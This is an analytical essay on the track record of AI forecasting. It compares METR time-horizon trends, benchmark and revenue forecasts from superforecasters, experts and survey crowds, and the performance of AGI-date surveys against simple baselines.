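Some readers rejected the whole framework. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the framework treats the development of AGI as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Critics objected that AI research never had a clear first trial, and that the odds of such a trial couldn't apply to all the later ones anyway. They added that research builds on earlier work, whereas one coin toss doesn't affect the next. Davidson replies that the estimates don't depend on the coin model, because the same numbers follow from a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires.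 A version in which researchers must reach several goals in turn also gave similar results for 2036.

A stronger reply is that the same prior covers every technology in the same classes, including machines that read minds. Few people would now expect those machines to arrive at the same time as AGI, so the prior can only be a starting point, which is how Davidson meant it. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and whether AGI had arrived. That person would know nothing about what AI can already do.

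### Past technologies and broken promises

The advice to start from past cases owes much to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who in 1993 distinguished two ways of forecasting a project. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, while one taking the outside view sets them aside and looks at how similar projects went. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum, which can study its own members and plans or look up how long earlier teams took. Other curricula are an obvious class to use there, but the outside view relies on cases "chosen to be similar in relevant respects", and people disagree about which respects are relevant for AI.

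In one such disagreement, Larsen prefers to compare AI with a new species rather than a new technology. The economist Robin Hanson has compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, a class with only two members.

Sceptics often take their base rate from earlier predictions about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such failures are fair evidence that researchers can be too optimistic, but they make a poor base rate. Until AGI arrives, every prediction of it whose date has passed is wrong by definition, however close AGI may be. The failures also aren't independent. If fifty people predicted AGI by 2000, the same fact made all fifty wrong, so they should count as about one failure. And many recent short-range predictions were too cautious, so a base rate drawn from those would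 suggest that forecasters underestimate progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the term "outside view" makes these disputes worse. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists what he has heard people use it for: reference classes, but also trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He also lists uses of "inside view", and Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class, and complains that the term gives the other methods a reputation they haven't earned. Tetlock's research supports looking up how often similar events have happened, but not lowering a probability because an event seems weird.

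Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they're using. One reviewer of the post called this too absolute, because people misuse plenty of good terms. The reviewer also said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their own predictions. Another reviewer kept the terms but used them to mark the difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

A standard that Kokotajlo credits to Yudkowsky matters more than the dispute over the word. Under this standard, a reference class needs a large sample of cases that closely resemble the one being forecast, and anything less is an analogy. The species, the two revolutions and the broken promises are therefore all analogies. They may still be good arguments, but nobody can calculate a reliable frequency from them.

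### A trend with several slopes

AI's own progress provides far more data, and METR's time horizons are the best-known series. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave about 210 days for the long run, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling times were 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

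These seemingly small differences grow when projected forward. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time horizon in November 2028 | In working months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 290 hours | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 1,730 hours | 10 |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 2,740 hours | 16 |

The fastest trend ends up more than nine times as high as the slowest. Statistical uncertainty about a single trend matters almost as much. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure ran from 107 to 161 days, which means 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years.

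A longer window contains more data, but a shorter one is more relevant if something has changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the faster pace since 2023 because that period better covers the use of advanced AI in research. In early 2026 there was also a reasonable case for the slower pace. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once this took up a large share of their computing power, they could no longer expand it so quickly, and some observers expected seven-month doublings to return by the end of the year. The fast pace continued, but forecasters could not have told from the past trend alone which argument was right.

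Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

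Time horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. An AGI could presumably handle tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. But METR warns that there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shorten. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about that rate can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

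### New tasks, new slope

METR has to keep adding harder tasks as models master the old ones. It enlarged the set in January, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Changing the tasks can change the trend as well as extend it. The January revision, which also brought new testing software, cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That raises projected growth over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold.

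If METR overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every model's time horizon would also be 50% too long, and on a logarithmic scale the trend line would move up without changing slope. If METR overestimated only the longest tasks, the newest models' time horizons would be overstated the most, and the line would become steeper. METR has human timings for few of its longer tasks and estimates the rest, so it concedes that it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

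A few tasks can also strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the time horizons of the leading models of 2025 were rising through the range from one to four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. In a research note, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five optimisation tasks accounted for most of the difference. At a doubling time of four months, that difference equals three months of progress.

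The same note shows that passing more easy tasks can even lower a model's time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failing a few very easy tasks flattens a model's curve, so it reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which moves the 50% mark to a shorter length.

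Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI in the range between 2 and 30 minutes, which may also have distorted the trend. Models crossed most of that range between GPT-4, whose time horizon was about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 59 minutes in early 2025. Some of the speed-up after 2023 may therefore come from how task difficulty is measured. This can't explain the fast pace since early 2025, because newer models' time horizons are well above 30 minutes.

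There is good evidence that the doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. A 10% change also matters more over a long projection. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 4.4, for example, reduces two years of growth from 64-fold to 44-fold.

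The November revision added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. A trend fitted to tasks with checkable answers is therefore a baseline only for those tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that time horizons for real work inside AI companies are dozens of times shorter.

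### When a baseline is a baseline

Other measures of AI progress raise the same problems. In November 2026, METR studied Anthropic's models using a capability index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph with different sets of models and found that the data also fitted a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A forecaster who accepts the jump will project slower progress from then on than one who assumes the rate doubled.

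Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability, because no measure of it has a unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If so, whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the units.

Whether a forecaster beats the baseline can even depend on how error is measured. Suppose the baseline predicts a time horizon of 10 hours, a forecaster predicts 50, and the actual figure is 27. The baseline is closer in hours, with an error of 17 against 23, but the forecaster is closer in ratio terms, because 50 is too high by a factor of 1.9 and 10 is too low by a factor of 2.7.

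The choice of window matters just as much. In March 2025, when the record was 59 minutes, a seven-month doubling time implied about 7 hours by November 2026, and a four-month one implied about 31. METR had published both doubling times, the second as a possibility. If we take 27 hours as the result, although it comes from newer tasks, a forecast of 15 hours would have beaten the slow trend but lost to the fast one. Its error on a logarithmic scale would have been 56% smaller than the slow trend's and nearly four times as large as the fast trend's.

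A baseline is more than another expert's opinion. Choosing one takes judgement, but after that anyone can do the arithmetic, and the rule stays the same when a new model comes out. Someone other than the forecaster can also make the choice. For time horizons, the rule could be to start from today's record among public models on METR's current tasks, double it every four months, and measure errors in doublings. A different rule might be just as reasonable, but the forecaster and the critic have to agree on one before either knows the result.

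## How forecasts of benchmarks and revenue have done

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress, and most participants expected slower progress than occurred. On questions about AI, they still usually beat a forecast of no change, because AI improved so much that almost any predicted rise was closer to the truth. Trend extrapolation is harder to beat, and only one of these groups has published a comparison with it. Anyone making that comparison for the other groups today has to use figures that were public at the time, but already knows which trend lasted.

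### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%, and Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022. The superforecasters' error was only 13% smaller than that of a forecast of no change from 6.9%.

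Other groups forecast the same benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt had the best calibration, while the forecasts of the superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, were the furthest below the results. A year later machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were again too low. The best scores in 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. Two results are too few to establish good calibration, but he didn't repeat the large error of the first year.

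In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts a much larger set of 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
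|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how quickly language models learned to reason. If they count as only one independent question, the evidence for trusting experts is about 3 to 1. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence. Although the experts did better, they still gave each result less than an even chance.

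The tournament's climate questions raise another doubt about the experts' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect progress in their own subject. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

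The institute also compared everyone's forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Like Tetlock's experts, the participants knew much more than the public but not enough to beat a simple rule.

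This comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly; AI benchmarks fit neither description. A no-change forecast would have missed the Olympiad result and the large rises on all three benchmarks, so the participants may well have beaten it on AI while losing to it on nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

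### Benchmark scores in 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest on what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most found it through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Epoch AI describes the respondents as probably more optimistic about rapid AI progress than almost anyone else.

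While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose scores raised the records on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The last column of the table uses these higher records as starting values, which favours the no-change forecast.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 (later 0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% smaller |
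| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 23% smaller |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% smaller |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% smaller |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% smaller |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% smaller |
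| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | almost 8 times as large |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but did much worse than it on public concern. Some respondents expected lost jobs and worries about safety to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a round number, such as 1% or 2%, to express a small rise. Public concern had hardly moved before, so even a rise that sounded small was much too large.

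The median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the outcome, partly by accident. The median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% too low and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high, so the overall median fell between them. The 24% score for o3 also came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, which later supplied the final result, measured 18.7% for the same model, so forecasters who started from 24% started a few points too high.

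The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, tested on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models released late in the year might have scored higher. If so, the forecast was too low.

Some of the largest errors came from plausible reasoning about how companies would behave. Many respondents thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores, since these would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks. Others said that the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate its past scores. The companies reported large gains, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies would work especially hard to raise their scores, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

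Nobody chose a trend baseline in advance, and some of the benchmarks had hardly any trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to roughly 25%, and extending that jump for a year would have been absurd. On RE-Bench, respondents who extrapolated from past progress got different numbers depending on the data they used. The table therefore shows that the crowd foresaw large improvements, but it doesn't show that the crowd could have beaten a sensible trend line.

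The crowd did beat at least one specialist, even though he had more recent information than the respondents. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he considered 75% a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump and to the benchmark's difficulty levels, which didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't.

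Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.) The Brier score for the three medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. A forecast that was certain of no change would have scored 1. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, but they show how easily a forecaster can beat a no-change forecast when every rating rises.

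### Revenue

Among the subjects that AI optimists focus on, the 2025 survey's largest error was on revenue. The three companies' combined revenue reached $30.4 billion a year, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Some forecasters may have misunderstood "annualized", which may explain a little of the error. But of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine explicitly used annualized figures and only two were clearly forecasting revenue for the full year.

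The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The next table applies both growth rates to both starting points.

| Starting point | Revenue doubles | Revenue triples |
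|---|---|---|
| $4.7bn, as given in the survey | $9.4bn | $14.1bn |
| $6.4bn, from the end of 2024 | $12.8bn | $19.2bn |

Only the baseline that triples revenue from the later starting point comes closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the crowd's forecast of $16 billion. So whether the crowd beat the trend depends on the growth rate assumed and on whether the baseline may use figures that most respondents didn't have. None of the baselines comes close to the actual revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold from its true starting point.

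Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's January forecast of $110 billion for those two and xAI implied that revenue would grow about 3.6-fold in a year. Growth at 2025's rate would have brought the total to about $145 billion. Her median now looks too low, though the result will probably fall within her wide range.

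Todd may have made the opposite mistake. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue was $225 billion, more than seven times the 2025 figure for the three in the survey, and he says this is the one forecast on which he may have been too optimistic. Both he and Cotra knew that revenue had recently grown nearly fivefold. Cotra expected growth to slow and Todd expected it to speed up, but a forecast that growth would continue at the previous year's rate may turn out to be more accurate than either.

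### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

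About 8.4 months were left in the year. Doubling every seven months would turn 1.5 hours into 3.4 hours in that time (1.2 doublings), and doubling every four months would turn it into 6.4 hours (2.1 doublings). The experts' median almost exactly matches the slower trend, though they may not have calculated it.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
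| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This record already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two forecasts. A trend baseline starting from it would have given 6.7 hours at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one. Moving the starting point by 18 days would have changed the baseline about as much as switching trends.

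METR's later results suggest that the panel's forecast will be well below the outcome. Naam compared the tasks AI can do inside two companies with time horizons inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The inferred time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. These are estimates, not METR measurements, but they favour Todd and the faster trend over the panel. If Naam is right that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in real research, a forecaster can predict the time horizon accurately and still be wrong about how useful AI will be.

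The panel had some reason to choose the slower trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted, as some other observers did, that the slower rate would return in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. So by spring 2026 there was about two years of evidence for the faster trend, at least in programming and mathematics.

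The same panel's forecasts in earlier surveys had also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five, while a forecast of 14% meant about two. The forecast was still much too low, but each problem changes the score by nearly seven points, so saying that GPT-5.2 reached 33% five years early makes the error sound more precise than it was.

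The AI Digest's respondents, mostly junior people who follow AI closely, forecast FrontierMath scores much better than a panel that included leading scientists and superforecasters, though the comparison is rough. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other members' forecasts. Months earlier, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% by the end of 2025. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel was closer when it estimated that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, as the actual figure was 5.7%.

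### Individual forecasters

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon has held up better than most of the panel's. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is between her 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. But METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks would take people rather than timing them, so the match could be partly luck. When ErnestScribbler re-analysed METR's earlier data to allow for failed human attempts, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A similar correction would raise the 27 hours to between 35 and 40, still just inside her range. If METR's estimates are systematically off by as much as the people it timed differed from one another, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

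Even 62 hours is well short of the 100 that Cotra expected after revising her forecast in March. She explained in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the previous record holder, and that it solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time and four of them reliably. She found it hard to believe that after ten more months of progress, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to find out, so her guess was about what a suitable test would show.

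Simple extrapolation would have led to much the same mistake. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, ten months of growth gives 68 hours with a four-month doubling time and 32 with a seven-month one. The four-month doubling time had been the better guide for two years, but it would have produced a forecast that was far too high because the starting measurement was unusually high and very uncertain. Her January forecast was closer, even though she made it with less information.

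The survey's forecasts for FrontierMath after o3 went wrong in the same way, though by less. In both cases, people who had been too cautious raised their forecasts too far after one surprising result. Arguments for an imminent jump can fail too. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. Progress was faster than before, but companies' large increases in reinforcement learning hadn't produced a very large leap.

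Todd's formal forecasts were also mixed. Three of the five results he reviewed fell within his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he expected. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Unlike many people, he didn't expect a time horizon of only three hours at an 80% success rate.

Hardly anyone predicted that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Eric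 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A benchmark trend couldn't have settled that argument, because someone who had predicted every FrontierMath score correctly would still have had to decide which score meant that AI could solve open problems. Expert judgement had the most room to improve on a simple rule here, but the typical expert's predicted date now looks about 28 years too late.

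### Crowds or individuals

The median of many forecasts will be close to the right answer if the forecasts scatter around it, even when most of them are far off. But pooling doesn't remove an error that the forecasters share. If their guesses scatter around half the right answer, the median will be about half too, however many people take part. Pooling helped so much in the 2022 tournament because the forecasts scattered around the right answer. The LEAP panel's time horizon forecasts look more like a shared error, since experts, superforecasters and the public had nearly identical medians, all of them too low.

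The AI Digest's respondents have the best record of the crowds on benchmarks. Their median was close on four of the five benchmarks, and its errors went in both directions. Some of this may be luck, because people who expect rapid progress will look skilled in a year of rapid progress. But optimism can't be the whole explanation, since respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, and those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

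Todd argues that the heads of AI companies also did well. He thinks they were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. What they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as predicted. Todd is summarizing public statements rather than scoring answers to fixed questions, and a six-month forecast that came true after a year can look good in a review even though it missed its deadline.

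Some individuals finished well ahead of the AI Digest's crowd. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters elsewhere, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its people, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. If the rankings were random, three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top 41 about one time in a thousand.

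The three weren't a random sample, though. They work together, share many views about AI, and were among the staff who agreed to publish their names. If their forecasts were similar enough to count as one, the chance of such a result rises to one in ten. The pattern of their results is a better reason to take them seriously. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, where change was slower. Raising every forecast would have helped on Cybench but hurt on public concern. They did worst on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where they expected too much progress.

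The pooled medians have so far earned more trust than any individual. They beat the no-change forecast on AI by a wide margin, and in the 2022 tournament they were clearly more accurate than typical individuals. Among individuals, Cotra has the strongest case, with a high rank in 2025 and a good time horizon forecast in January 2026, but her later revision and her revenue forecast weaken it. Neither Cotra nor any crowd has been shown to beat a trend line chosen beforehand. The crowd lost the only published test, which mixed AI with other subjects.

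The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project collected forecasts for 2026 in a survey that closed on 25 January. Once the questions resolve, the results will show whether the people who ranked highly in 2025 do so again.

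## How AGI dates and scenarios have done

People were predicting human-level AI before the field had a name. One of the most quoted forecasts is Herbert Simon's from 1965, which predicted it within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both were wrong, but people quote them for that reason, so they are poor evidence of what most researchers thought. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

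### Early dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger sample, a database of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single median year and tested two old jokes. The data didn't support the first, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, held up better, as the most common prediction was a date 15 to 25 years ahead.

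Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. They had thought the column showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The label "expert authority" apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared the groups properly.

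| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse, and the difference doesn't mean that any group is more accurate. AGI researchers may know more, or, as Grace (2015) suspected in *Update on all the AI predictions*, optimists may be more likely to work on AGI. She added that predictions of short timelines are more likely to be published, and that people mean different things by human-level AI. Some mean software that can undercut a human worker, while others require consciousness or the ability to write poetry.

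The joke that AGI is always twenty years away describes a bad forecasting method, but it doesn't prove that the predicted dates are wrong. Someone who says "twenty years" every year is ignoring the evidence, and will be too early for decades, right once and too late after that. Many of the newer predictions also can't be checked yet, because the median date among those made since 2000 was 2042.

### Surveys of AI researchers

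Surveys collect forecasts from people who would never have published a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace has run a series of larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

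The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT came out during that year, but the 2023 survey also took respondents from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

The wording of the question mattered far more than the year of the survey. When the 2016 survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2138, 77 years later than when it asked about every task. In 2023 the gap was still 69 years, so people who think AGI is near and people who think it is a century away can cite the same survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that switching to the median when pooling respondents' probabilities would also greatly change the combined forecast.

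### Did the researchers get the milestones right?

Nobody can score those dates yet, but the 2016 respondents also dated 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded these as of 2023. He counted six that came earlier than the median date and six that came later, with only one outside the experts' 90% range. By the dates in his table, however, seven or eight were late. Researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play poker at championship level in 2019, and he judged both forecasts exactly right.

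In summer 2022, Grace's team put the same questions to 740 researchers, who did much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the respondents' new median dates and eight of them outside their 90% range. The respondents expected AI to play poker at a championship level in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had placed between four and ten years away.

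Alexander suspects that the first survey looked good and its repeat looked bad because many respondents don't work out a date, but name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty. The predicted date for the median milestone moved by three years between the surveys. It would not have moved if the experts had held a steady view of when each milestone would fall, and it would have moved by six years if they had always named the same number of years. Saying "about six years" for a moderately hard problem worked well in 2016 but badly in 2022, when the answer was a few months.

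A suitable baseline for these surveys would therefore be a rule that puts every milestone the same number of years away. Such a rule has no discrimination, because it doesn't predict which tasks AI will master first. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had very little discrimination themselves, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and what happened.

The 2016 survey forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. At that point, readers could see which milestones were overdue, but they could identify a date as far too late only if AI had already reached the milestone. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In the 2022 survey, the median was 2037. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the 2066 date was about 40 years too late.

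The December 2024 survey was wrong on the same subject. Its median date for AI solving a major open problem was around 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey. One early result doesn't necessarily show poor forecasting, since half of all events should come before their median date. But if the chance were the same every year, a median more than 29 years away would imply only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months.

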